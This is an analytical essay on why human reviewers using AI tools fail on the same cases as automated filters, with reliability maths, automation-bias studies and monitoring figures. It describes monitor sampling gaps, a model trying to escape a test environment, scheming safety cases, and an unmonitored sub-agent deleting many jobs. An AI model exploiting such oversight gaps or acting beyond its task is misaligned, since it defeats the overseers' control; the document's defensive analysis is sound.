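# How AI tools used by human reviewers make human and automated safeguards fail together

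## Layered safeguards and the AI tools their reviewers use

A safeguard layer is a barrier, human or automated, that can stop a harmful case before it does damage. Companies that run AI services commonly combine two layers. An automated filter, such as an AI classifier or monitor, checks cases as they arrive, and human reviewers look at some of those cases and can catch what the filter missed. This pairing is appealing because people and software tend to make different mistakes. But the reviewers may also use an AI tool, which gives them flags, summaries, scores or recommendations. If the tool misses the same thing as the filter, the reviewer can easily miss it too. Both layers then fail on the same cases, so assuming that they fail independently underestimates the risk.

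### Why engineers stack layers

Layering safeguards is a much older practice than AI. Nuclear engineers call it defence in depth. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Defense in depth* describes several independent and redundant layers, arranged so that a plant never depends on a single layer, however robust. Designers want these extra layers partly because they cannot foresee or fully describe every accident in advance (NRC, 2016).

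The same account lists redundancy and independence as separate principles. A plant has redundancy when more than one component does the same job, for example several pumps where one would do. It has independence when the failure of one component does not cause the others to fail or make their failure more likely. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) gives an example from ATLAS, a large detector at the CERN particle physics laboratory. One system runs the detector from day to day. A separate safety system can put the equipment into a safe state without using the routine controls, so a fault in those controls need not disable the safety system.

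Redundant safeguards protect much less when they aren't independent. *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, from the US advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the example of someone with an important appointment who sets several clock radios, some to a buzzer and others to different stations. If one clock breaks, the others still go off, but a power cut silences them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which two or more layers fail for one shared reason.

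Analysts draw fault trees to estimate how often all the layers fail together. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works backwards to its causes, as Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) explain in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual. Gates connect the causes. An OR gate means any one of them is enough, and an AND gate means all must occur together. For a filter backed by a reviewer, the top outcome is "a harmful case gets through", and an AND gate beneath it joins "the filter misses" to "the reviewer misses".

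An event tree starts with a harmful case and branches at each layer, according to whether that layer stops the case. The probability of each branch depends on what happened at the earlier layers. For a reviewer who comes after a filter, the tree therefore uses the conditional miss rate, which is how often the reviewer misses harmful cases that the filter missed. If the layers are independent, this equals the reviewer's ordinary miss rate, so the analyst can multiply that rate by the filter's. For example, two independent layers that each miss one harmful case in ten will together miss one in a hundred.

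Multiplying the layers' failure rates badly underestimates the risk when the layers share a weakness. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three components that each fail one time in a thousand. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a billion. But if 1% of failures come from something that affects all three, such as a manufacturing flaw that inspectors overlooked, they fail together about one time in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. The numbers are illustrative, but in general, when redundancy makes it very rare for all the layers to fail independently, even a small shared cause can account for most of the remaining risk.

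### Automation bias

A machine and the person who checks it can fail together because the person relies on a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, described the automated cue as a shortcut, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias produces omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which someone follows machine advice that is wrong. A reviewer can therefore miss a harmful case because the tool raises no flag or because it recommends clearing the case.

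In an experiment that Skitka described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students flew simulated trials containing 100 events that called for a response. Half the students had an aid that announced events but failed to announce six of them. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always accurate, but they still missed 41% of the six events, compared with 3% for the students who had only the gauges. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed it about 65% of the time. Trained pilots were vulnerable too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) recounts a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters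 had reminded them of five other fire indicators. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

The aid in Skitka's experiment still improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84, even though the aid sharply lowered performance on the few events it failed to announce. For someone who works alone with an aid, that tradeoff can be worthwhile. For a reviewer whose job is to back up a filter, average accuracy is the wrong measure, because the cases that matter are those the filter has already missed. If the review tool tends to fail on those same cases, it can improve the reviewer's overall accuracy while weakening the backup.

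In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all using the same fallible aid, and found no significant difference in omission or commission errors. Training that explained both kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The participants were novices, and the second crew member also had multiplication problems to do, so the experiment does not establish how two professional reviewers would perform. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) presents case studies of the problem in Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defence.

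### One case through two layers

A hypothetical company offers an AI chatbot. Its automated filter checks conversations for misuse, and its human reviewers back the filter up. This arrangement is common. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes combining automated systems with human review to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* says that the company runs classifiers on text, images and audio in real time, and its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that a trained team helps to review reports from users. The stakes can be high because, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

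Suppose a user of the invented chatbot wants to trick pensioners into giving up their bank details. He never asks outright for help with this. Over an afternoon, he requests a polite letter from a bank's security team, a version in simpler language, a list of the worries older customers have about online banking, and then a short telephone script. Each request could have come from a real bank's communications office. The filter gives the conversation a low risk score and mistakenly lets it through.

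The reviewers can catch the case only if it reaches them. If they saw only what the filter had flagged, they could correct its false alarms but not its misses. So the company also sends them user complaints and a sample of unflagged conversations, and this wider pool includes the pensioner letters. A review tool can then be used at any of three points.

**Choosing the queue.** The pool holds more conversations than the reviewers can read, so a tool ranks them. If the ranking uses the filter's score, or comes from a model that evaluates conversations much as the filter does, the letters rank near the bottom and no reviewer opens them. A ranking based on different evidence, such as the account's history, might place them near the top.

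**Summarising the case.** Suppose a reviewer does open the conversation. It is long, and the tool summarises it in one line as "the user is drafting customer letters for a bank". That summary is defensible, but it omits the pattern that reveals the fraud. A reviewer who stops there has judged only the summary. Summaries can also help, and they are already in use. Anthropic has described a system that summarises how people use its models, then summarises those summaries to bring worrying patterns to human reviewers. It flagged attempts to buy precursors for explosives, a harm its instructions had not explicitly covered.

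The tool may go further and recommend a verdict of "no violation", perhaps with a confidence score and a button to accept. A reviewer who has doubts then has to reject the recommendation and find time to explain why. If the filter has missed a violation and the reviewer accepts the tool's wrong verdict, the reviewer makes a commission error and the case becomes a joint miss, in which both layers let the violation through.

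### Why the dependence is hard to see

A typical diagram of this system shows the filter and human review as two boxes joined by an arrow, but leaves out what the reviewer reads. Someone who turns the diagram into a fault tree will put the two boxes under an AND gate and look for a miss rate for each, with no indication from the diagram that one rate depends on the other.

Standard engineering advice only partly helps analysts find these shared failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend looking for common causes wherever a design has identical active components, such as two valves of the same make. A classifier and a human reviewer are not identical components, so this rule would not lead an analyst to check them. They also note that fault trees generally leave out people's errors of commission, because it is hard to bound the possible errors or assign them probabilities. Their advice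 to include supporting systems, such as power and cooling supplies, is more useful because it shows which components depend on one another. A review tool is also a supporting system, so it belongs in the fault tree.

Written safety arguments can have the same gap. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind wrote one to show that its models lacked the ability to scheme, or pursue hidden aims against their developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the safety case did not adequately specify, in operational terms, what the human oversight consisted of. It adds that such oversight is open to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure. Without a description of what the overseers see and do, an outsider cannot tell whether they form a second layer of protection or repeat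 the first.

Records of finished reviews don't reveal the problem either. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective article, uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. The records look the same whether a reviewer studied a case and agreed with the tool or just clicked through. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a warning sign, which is that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not really reviewing. This check would expose the worst rubber-stamping but not omission errors, because a reviewer has nothing to override when the tool raises no flag. A reviewer might reject dozens of false alarms a week, and so appear independent in the statistics, but still miss nearly everything the tool misses.

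### Where the evidence comes from

The same structure turns up well outside chatbot companies, with a different harmful case and a different person at the end of the line.

| Setting | Case to stop | Reviewer | What a review tool may supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI service (the running example) | Misuse of the chatbot | Safety staff | Ranked queue, summary, suggested verdict |
| Mammography | A cancer visible on the X-ray | Radiologist | Marks on the image, risk score, suggested assessment |
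| Content moderation | A post that breaks the platform's rules | Moderator | Flags, explanation, suggested decision |
| Data labelling | A wrong label in data that trains or tests a model | Annotator or expert | Suggested label |
| Approval of AI agents' actions | A harmful command or transaction | User or engineer | Description of the action, risk warning |

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks itself, such as by running commands on a computer. Human review of an agent may begin with an alert from an automated safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. In data labelling, mistakes can also affect later filtering, because a filter trained on wrong labels may repeat them.

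Much of the measured evidence comes from medicine, especially mammography, mainly because a biopsy or later diagnosis can establish whether a woman had cancer. Researchers can therefore count the cases that a radiologist missed. They can also show radiologists the same images with and without an AI tool, or plant a wrong recommendation and see who follows it. A fraud that gets past a chatbot's filter and its reviewers may never be discovered, so the company cannot count it as a miss. Applying the medical numbers to other fields requires some care, because tumours do not adapt to avoid detection, while a fraudster who finds a wording that gets past both layers can use it again.

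## Calculating the chance that filter and reviewer both miss

Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful cases, and a reviewer working unaided misses 20%. If the two fail independently, they both miss 10% × 20% = 2% of harmful cases.

Now the company starts showing the reviewer the filter's verdict. The reviewer looks hard at harmful cases the filter has flagged and misses only 5% of them, but tends to trust the filter on harmful cases it has passed and misses 70% of those. The reviewer's overall miss rate falls to 90% × 5% + 10% × 70% = 11.5%, but the joint miss rate rises to 10% × 70% = 7%. These numbers are invented. Counting 1,000 harmful cases makes it easier to see how both results can be true.

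| | Misses among the 900 cases the filter caught | Misses among the 100 cases the filter missed | All reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reviewer, independent of the filter | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Reviewer who sees the filter's verdict | 45 | 70 | 115 |

The verdict prevents 135 reviewer misses among the cases the filter caught and adds 50 among the cases it missed. The reviewer's average improves because the filter is usually right. But among the 100 cases the filter missed, where a backup is needed, the reviewer now catches 30 instead of 80.

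A reviewer's overall accuracy would improve even if they caught none of the 100 cases that the filter misses. They would then miss 145 cases in total, compared with 200 for the unaided reviewer. A company that tracked only its reviewers' overall accuracy would therefore record a success.

The 70% is the number that matters most here, and later sections report measured values.

### Who can stop the case

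Whether showing the reviewer the filter's verdict does harm depends on how the company combines the two decisions. In some systems, the filter blocks whatever it flags, and the reviewer can block what the filter passed. A harmful case then gets through only if both miss it, so showing the verdict raises the number that get through from 20 to 70 per thousand.

In other systems the human decides alone and the software only advises. Anything the reviewer misses gets through, even if the software flagged it, so showing the reviewer the software's verdict lowers the number of misses from 200 to 115. Computer-aided mammography works like this, because a mark the software puts on the image leads to further tests only if the radiologist agrees.

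A service can also mix the two, for example by blocking high-scoring cases automatically and leaving the rest to a reviewer. The analyst then has to calculate the chance of a miss separately for each group. The analyst should also check whether reviewers can release cases that the filter has blocked. If they can, a reviewer could still let through a case that the filter correctly blocked.

Nuclear engineers have known for decades that dependence between tasks can raise or lower the chance of failure. Swain and Guttmann (1980) give an example in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a manual for estimating how often plant operators make mistakes. Three tasks have error rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. If only one task must succeed, moving from low to high dependence raises the chance of failure from roughly 0.02% to roughly 1%. If all three must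 succeed, the same change lowers it from 6% to 5.5%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer attempts.

### A model from breast screening

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) is the standard treatment of a person using a fallible aid. It models a tool that marks suspicious features on mammograms for a radiologist, who then decides whether to recall the patient. The model covers only patients who have cancer, so every failure is a miss.

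They first modelled the procedure that the tool's designers intended. The radiologist examines the images alone, then checks anything new that the tool has marked. A cancer goes unnoticed only if both the radiologist and the tool overlook it. Once a feature has been noticed, the radiologist must judge it correctly without any backup from the tool.

Strigini and colleagues doubted that this model would hold in practice. Radiologists might let the marks guide their reading from the start, perhaps without realising it. Noticing a feature and judging it may not be separate steps, so researchers could struggle to measure them separately. A radiologist might also judge a feature differently because the tool had marked it.

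Their second model makes none of these assumptions. It needs only the tool's miss rate and two miss rates for the radiologist, one for cases where the tool is right and one for cases where it misses. With a vertical bar meaning "given that", the equation is:

P(human misses) = P(tool right) × P(human misses | tool right) + P(tool misses) × P(human misses | tool misses)

This calculation gave the 11.5% above. The second product is the joint miss rate, which was 7%. Its last factor is the conditional miss rate.

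Some cancers are much harder to find than others, so the paper applies the equation separately to each class of case and weights the results by how common each class is. Its worked example has two classes, with made-up but realistic rates.

| Class of case | Share of cases in the field | Tool misses | Radiologist misses when the tool is right | Radiologist misses when the tool misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
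| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

The radiologist misses 14.3% of the easy cases and 60.5% of the difficult ones, for an overall failure probability of 0.189. In a trial where 20% of the cases were difficult, the same radiologist with the same tool would fail with probability 0.235. Anyone applying a trial's miss rate to a different mix of cases therefore needs to adjust it first.

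Suppose the designers can cut the tool's misses tenfold, but only on either the easy or the difficult cases. Doing so on the difficult cases lowers the overall failure probability from 0.189 to 0.171, compared with 0.187 for the easy cases, even though easy cases are nine times as common.

The difference comes from how much the tool's mistakes matter to the radiologist. For each class x, the model defines:

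t(x) = P(human misses | tool misses) − P(human misses | tool right)

Strigini and colleagues call this difference an importance index or a coherence index. An index of 1 means that the human is right exactly when the tool is right, and an index of 0 means that the human does equally well whether the tool is right or wrong. The index is 0.04 for the easy cases, 0.5 for the difficult ones, and 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 in the opening example.

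The index also shows how much a better tool can help. Within a class, the human's miss rate equals P(human misses | tool right) + P(tool misses) × t(x). A perfect tool would remove only the second term. In the mammography example, the radiologist would still miss 14% of easy cases and 40% of difficult ones, or 16.6% overall, unless the radiologist's own skill improved.

That calculation assumes that people's behavior stays the same when the tool changes, which is reasonable only for small changes. Radiologists might pay less attention if they thought the tool had become more reliable. But cancers are rare in screening and the tool seldom misses them, so radiologists may not see enough of its misses to notice any change. The model also leaves out false alarms. A designer can often reduce misses sharply by making a tool flag more cases, but too many false flags can make it useless.

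Using averages understates the risk in this example. The tool misses 10.4% of all field cases, and the average index is 0.086. Putting those averages in the formula gives a failure probability of 0.175, below the true 0.189, because the tool fails most often on the cases where its failures matter most. The error is larger for joint misses, where multiplying the tool's overall miss rate by the radiologist's gives about 2%, but the class-by-class rates give 4.8%.

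### Hard cases and the influence of the tool

A high coherence index does not prove that the tool influences the human. As Strigini and colleagues point out, a class may contain easier cases that both catch and harder ones that both miss, and the index would then be high even if the human ignored the tool.

Two layers can therefore miss the same cases for two quite different reasons. The cases may be hard for both, or the tool may lead the reviewer to the wrong answer. For layers that work separately, the first effect appears as a covariance term:

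P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(reviewer misses) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the filter and the reviewer are likely to miss the same cases. If it is zero, multiplying their miss rates gives the chance that both miss. If it is positive, joint misses are more common than multiplication predicts. It can also be negative, which designers would prefer because each layer then tends to catch the cases that the other is likely to miss.

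To add shared difficulty to the opening example, suppose that 80% of harmful cases are easy, and that the filter misses 2.5% of them and the unaided reviewer 10%. The other 20% are hard, and the filter misses 40% of those and the reviewer 60%. The overall miss rates are still 10% for the filter and 20% for the reviewer. But both miss 0.25% of the easy cases and 24% of the hard ones, which comes to 5% of all harmful cases. The reviewer therefore misses half of what the filter misses, even without seeing its verdict. The pensioner fraud described earlier could be a hard case, since each message looks innocent to both software and people.

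Software engineers had the same problem when they tried to make programs reliable by having several teams write separate versions. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of one program and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. According to later theory, this can happen even without shared code because some inputs are harder than others.

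When the example includes shared difficulty, showing the verdict raises the conditional miss rate from 50% to 70%, and the joint miss rate from 5% to 7%. Independent layers would produce 2 of those 7 percentage points, shared difficulty adds 3, and the tool's influence adds 2. Hiding the verdict would remove only the 2 points from the tool's influence. To reduce the 3 from shared difficulty, the company would need reviewers with different evidence or expertise. In the original example, which had no shared difficulty, hiding the verdict would remove 5 points.

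The joint miss rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. An analyst also needs to know how well reviewers do on the same kinds of cases without the tool, which requires a deliberate test.

### Correlation and the beta factor

Analysts often summarise dependence in a single number. One choice is the correlation ρ between the two layers' misses, which Ghanem and Al-Bander use for an AI system and its auditor. If the layers miss cases with probabilities pA and pB, then:

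P(both miss) = pA × pB + ρ × √[pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB)]

For a filter that misses 10% and a reviewer who misses 20%, the square root is 0.12, so the joint miss rate is 2% plus 12% times ρ. A correlation of only 0.25 gives the 5% found above for shared difficulty. The reviewer who sees the filter's verdict misses 11.5% overall, and a joint miss rate of 7% then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61.

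When two layers have different miss rates, their correlation can't reach 1. If the filter misses 10% and the reviewer misses 20%, the joint miss rate can't exceed 10%, so the highest possible correlation is about 0.67. A correlation of 0.6 may therefore mean that the reviewer catches very little of what the filter misses.

The beta factor is easier to interpret. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In the NASA manual's three-component example, beta was 0.01. To apply it to a filter and a reviewer, let β be the share of the filter's misses whose cause also makes the reviewer miss, and let q be the reviewer's miss rate on the rest. Then:

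conditional miss rate = β + (1 − β) × q

joint miss rate = filter's miss rate × conditional miss rate

If q is 20%, a conditional miss rate of 70% corresponds to a beta of 0.625. This is far above the values engineers usually expect for equipment. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a range of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 for programmable electronics of diverse design. With a beta of 0.05, the joint miss rate in the example would be only 2.4%.

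Engineers who lack failure data can estimate beta with a checklist. The method in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) grades a system on eight subfactors, adds up the points and divides by 51,000. Beta ranges from 0.001 for the best grade on every subfactor to 0.3 for the worst. The checklist was not designed for a component that reads another component's answer before giving its own. In the example, a beta of 0.3 would mean a joint miss rate of 4.4%, so an analyst using the checklist could not reach 7% even with the worst grades.

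Estimating beta from an inventory of shared parts can also make it too low. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a human who repeats a check shares no model, training data or software with the AI system, but may still find the same cases hard. Their own formula assumes, as they acknowledge, that misses are independent when no parts are shared. A review tool can also bring a shared model back into the human's check.

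The beta model implies that companies can't fix the problem by hiring more reviewers who see the same misleading verdict. Suppose 62.5% of the filter's misses have a cause that also makes any reviewer who sees the verdict miss them. A second reviewer who sees it helps only with the remaining misses, so the joint miss rate falls from 7% with one reviewer to 6.4% with two. Adding more reviewers could never bring it below 6.25%. One reviewer who worked independently would bring it down to 2%.

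That floor may be too pessimistic. A 70% conditional miss rate could also mean that each reviewer has a separate 70% chance of missing any case the filter misses, with no case that every reviewer is certain to miss. Two reviewers would then both miss 49% of the filter's misses, for a joint miss rate of 4.9%. Ghanem and Al-Bander make the same qualification about their model, in which a correlation between two reviewers sets an upper limit on the floor but does not show where the floor is. To locate the floor, a company would have to look at how several reviewers do on the same cases.

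### Dependence levels for human checkers

Nuclear analysts often have to estimate the dependence between people's actions without any data. Swain and Guttmann defined five levels of dependence for this purpose, as part of a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). The analyst starts with k, the chance that someone would fail a task considered on its own, and picks the level that describes how strongly an earlier failure affects performance on that task. In the opening example, the earlier failure is the filter's miss and k is the reviewer's unaided miss rate of 20%.

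| Level of dependence | Formula for the conditional miss rate | Conditional miss rate if k = 20% | Joint miss rate if the filter misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20% | 2% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 24% | 2.4% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 31% | 3.1% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 60% | 6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

All five formulas have the same form as the beta equation. Each moves the conditional miss rate a fixed share of the way from k to 100%. That share is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. The 7% in the opening example falls between high and complete dependence.

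Low dependence makes little difference here because the reviewer is already fairly unreliable. It matters much more when the reviewer is very good. If the reviewer missed only one case in a thousand, low dependence would raise the conditional miss rate to about 5%, which is about fifty times higher. Much of the apparent benefit of an excellent reviewer therefore depends on assuming that the filter and reviewer fail independently.

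The handbook's advice on choosing a level of dependence applies well to review tools. Dependence increases when two actions are close in time and space, when they belong to the same function, and when the people involved have similar training and status. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should choose the higher one. Swain and Guttmann consider complete independence between one person's work and another's check of it "most unusual".

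They illustrate the levels with someone checking his own tax return. If he adds a column of figures again in the same direction, dependence is high. If he adds it in the other direction, dependence is low but not zero, because he may misread the same badly written 3 as an 8. If he waits a day and repeats the arithmetic without looking at his earlier work, the two calculations are practically independent. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, he will probably misunderstand it again, even a day later. A reviewer who rereads a tool's summary is much like someone adding the column twice in the same direction. Reading the original conversation offers more protection, though an ambiguous policy may still lead the reviewer and the filter to the same mistake.

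These levels are a rough guide. The handbook describes the values behind them as interim and recommends using real data whenever they exist. Yang and Park (2026) observe in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that analysts have used the equations unchanged for over four decades, although nobody documented a technical basis for the values.

Yang and Park turn the formula around so that analysts can estimate dependence from counts. If the first action failed w times, and the second failed on m of those occasions, then:

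degree of dependence = (m − w × k) / (w × (1 − k))

They tried this on student operators running a simulated nuclear plant startup. Across eight pairs of actions, the estimates ran from about 20% to 100%. Only the two pairs at 100% had both actions in the same area of the control interface. The estimates are shaky because each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures, and the researchers had to assume a value for k because they could not estimate it from their data. Still, the spread suggests that a single standard level would fit many pairs badly.

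The meaning of the result also depends on k. In the opening example, the filter misses 100 cases (w), and the reviewer also misses 70 of them (m). If k is the reviewer's overall unaided miss rate of 20%, the formula gives 62.5%, which includes the effects of both shared difficulty and the tool's influence. If the unaided reviewer would have missed 50% of those 100 cases, setting k to 50% gives 40%, which isolates the tool's influence.

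The NRC's later guidance, IDHEAS-DEP, has analysts examine in more detail how the first failure changes the conditions for the next action. They first decide whether the two failures are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between, then adjust the error probability to reflect the changed context. This suits review tools well, because a wrong verdict or summary changes the information the reviewer relies on.

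### When multiplying the miss rates is right

Some authors multiply human and AI miss rates to argue for using AI in safety work. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, responds to a laboratory safety benchmark whose creators judged current models unsafe to deploy because the models identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that this judgment should instead depend on how many hazards the person and the AI both miss.

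If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and the AI spots 70%, multiplying their miss rates gives a 20% × 30% = 6% chance that both miss a hazard. With a weaker AI that spots 60%, the chance is 8%. A tired researcher on a night shift who misses 50% of hazards alone would miss only 15% with the better AI. On these figures, even a mediocre AI improves safety a lot.

The calculation is right under two conditions. The first is that the researcher acts on every correct warning. The AI spots 70% of hazards, and the researcher alone would have overlooked a fifth of those, or 14% of all hazards. If the researcher ignores half of the warnings about that 14%, the failure rate rises from 6% to 13%. Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on people being willing to act on the AI's prompts.

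The second condition is that the researcher still misses only 20% of the hazards that the AI misses. This requires that those hazards are no harder than average for a person to spot, and that the researcher looks just as carefully when the AI flags nothing. The AI and the researcher can fail for different reasons and still miss the same hazards. Radpour correctly notes that a language model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision in an emergency, which is a reason to expect different errors, but both the model and a tired person might miss a poorly documented chemical hazard. The multiplication also leaves out uncritical deference to wrong AI outputs, which Radpour describes as part of the most dangerous situation.

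Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is good evidence that AI can help clinicians overall, but it does not show that the AI's errors and the clinicians' errors are independent. The opening example has a similar improvement, from 20% to 11.5%, even though its conditional miss rate is 70%.

The broader conclusion, that an imperfect AI can make a person safer, holds even if the person is much more likely to miss the hazards that the AI misses. If the researcher acts on every correct warning, adding the 70% AI reduces the failure rate as long as the researcher misses fewer than two-thirds of those hazards. So Radpour is probably right to reject a fixed accuracy threshold, even though the 6% figure is likely too optimistic.

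This argument does not apply to a reviewer who backs up an existing filter. Radpour compares a person alone with a person who has an AI, so everything the AI catches counts as a possible gain. A company with an automatic filter already has the filter's catches. Showing the filter's verdict to the reviewer adds no new detections and can only change how the reviewer handles the cases.

Suppose instead that the review tool works independently of the filter and also misses 10% of harmful cases. The reviewer relies on it as heavily as before, missing 5% of harmful cases when the tool is right and 70% when it is wrong. Of the 100 harmful cases per thousand that the filter misses, the tool catches 90, and the reviewer misses an average of 4.5 of those. The reviewer also misses an average of 7 of the 10 that the tool misses. The joint miss rate is therefore 1.15%, compared with 2% for an unaided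 reviewer and 7% for a reviewer who sees the filter's own verdict.

If reviewers behave the same way, the tool makes them a better backup to the filter as long as it misses less than about 23% of the cases the filter misses. If an unaided reviewer would miss half of those cases, the limit rises to about 69%. A company choosing a review tool therefore needs to know the tool's miss rate on cases the filter misses, which may be much higher than its overall miss rate, especially if the tool and the filter share a model.

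## Flags and queues that decide what the reviewer looks at

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer looks at every case the filter passes. Few services could pay for that much review. Software usually chooses which cases reach a person, and software may also mark the parts that look suspicious before the reviewer opens a case. Either step can make the reviewer miss what the filter missed.

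### Cases that never reach the reviewer

If reviewers see only what the filter flags, the conditional miss rate is 100%, however skilled they are. A common remedy is to send them a random sample of the unflagged cases as well. Let s be the share of unflagged cases in the sample, and h the reviewer's unaided miss rate. To stop a harmful case that the filter missed, the sample must include it, which has probability s, and the reviewer must then recognise it, which has probability 1 − h. So:

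conditional miss rate = 1 − s × (1 − h)

With 1% sampling and h = 20%, this is 1 − 0.01 × 0.8 = 99.2%.

| Share of unflagged cases that reviewers read | Conditional miss rate if h = 20% | Joint miss rate if the filter misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 1% | 99.2% | 9.92% |
| 10% | 92% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 60% | 6% |
| 100% | 20% | 2% |

The formula rearranges to (1 − s) + s × h, which is the beta equation with β = 1 − s. At 1% sampling, β is 0.99. Better reviewers barely help, because even perfect reviewers would leave the conditional miss rate at 99%. Shared difficulty raises that rate slightly. If reviewers would miss half of the cases that the filter misses, as in the earlier example with easy and hard cases, h is 50% and the rate is 99.5%.

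A random sample is more useful for measuring the filter than for backing it up, but it measures rare harms poorly too. Suppose a filter passes a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Reviewers who read a random 1% of the million will catch 0.8 harmful conversations on average, and they have a 45% chance of catching none. Sampling works better against people who keep offending. By the same arithmetic, a fraudster with 100 harmful conversations has a 55% chance of being caught at least once, if the sampling is random and each conversation is equally easy to recognise.

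Companies can catch more of the filter's misses by choosing which cases to review than by sampling at random. In a ranked queue, s is the share of the filter's misses that reach a reviewer, which can differ greatly from the share of all cases that do. If reviewers had time for 1% of the pool and user complaints made the missed cases 20 times as likely to be read, reviewers would see 20% of the misses, and the conditional miss rate would fall to 84%. Ranking by the filter's own score can make reviewers less likely to see the misses, as with the pensioner letters described earlier.

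Content moderation services can also use a second model to shorten the review queue. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2025) evaluated five ways of combining a language model with human raters, using 50,000 comments and a pilot in a live review queue. These include having the model remove clearly harmless comments before anyone reads them, check raters' decisions for possible errors, and supply useful context. The researchers found opportunities to improve both the raters' capacity and the quality of detection.

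These arrangements affect joint misses differently. A model that checks for errors after the rater has decided cannot influence that first decision. A model that removes comments before review guarantees a human miss whenever it removes a harmful one, but it can help when reviewers are short of time. For example, if reviewers can read 10% of the pool, and the model removes 60% of the pool along with 30% of the harmful cases that the filter missed, they can read a quarter of what remains. They then see 70% × 25% = 17.5% of the filter's misses instead of 10%. In general, removal helps if the model discards a smaller share of the filter's misses than of the whole pool and reviewers use the time saved to read more unflagged cases.

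Some systems use several AI stages before a person reads anything. Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page a non-binding plan from October 2024 in which a small model scans content, a more advanced model examines anything suspicious, and human reviewers handle edge cases. The small model saves money, but content it misses does not reach the advanced model or the human reviewers by this route.

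*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) gives more recent figures for Anthropic's internal traffic. AI monitors check all of some kinds of agent output, 25% of the impactful actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of the rest. Another automated stage removes false positives and passes about 50 records of agents' work a week to researchers. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If that sampling is random, any single harmful action there has at most a 0.2% chance of reaching a person by this path.

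Some activity was never monitored. In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff learned of the activity.

### One setting that disabled blocking and review

Anthropic also had a gap that affected human and automated safeguards at the same time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it, based on the company's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on these conversations. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.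 Many of the vendors lacked screening that could have stopped someone seeking such a weapon.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to review. This was a common-cause failure, and it did not depend on how good the classifiers or reviewers were.

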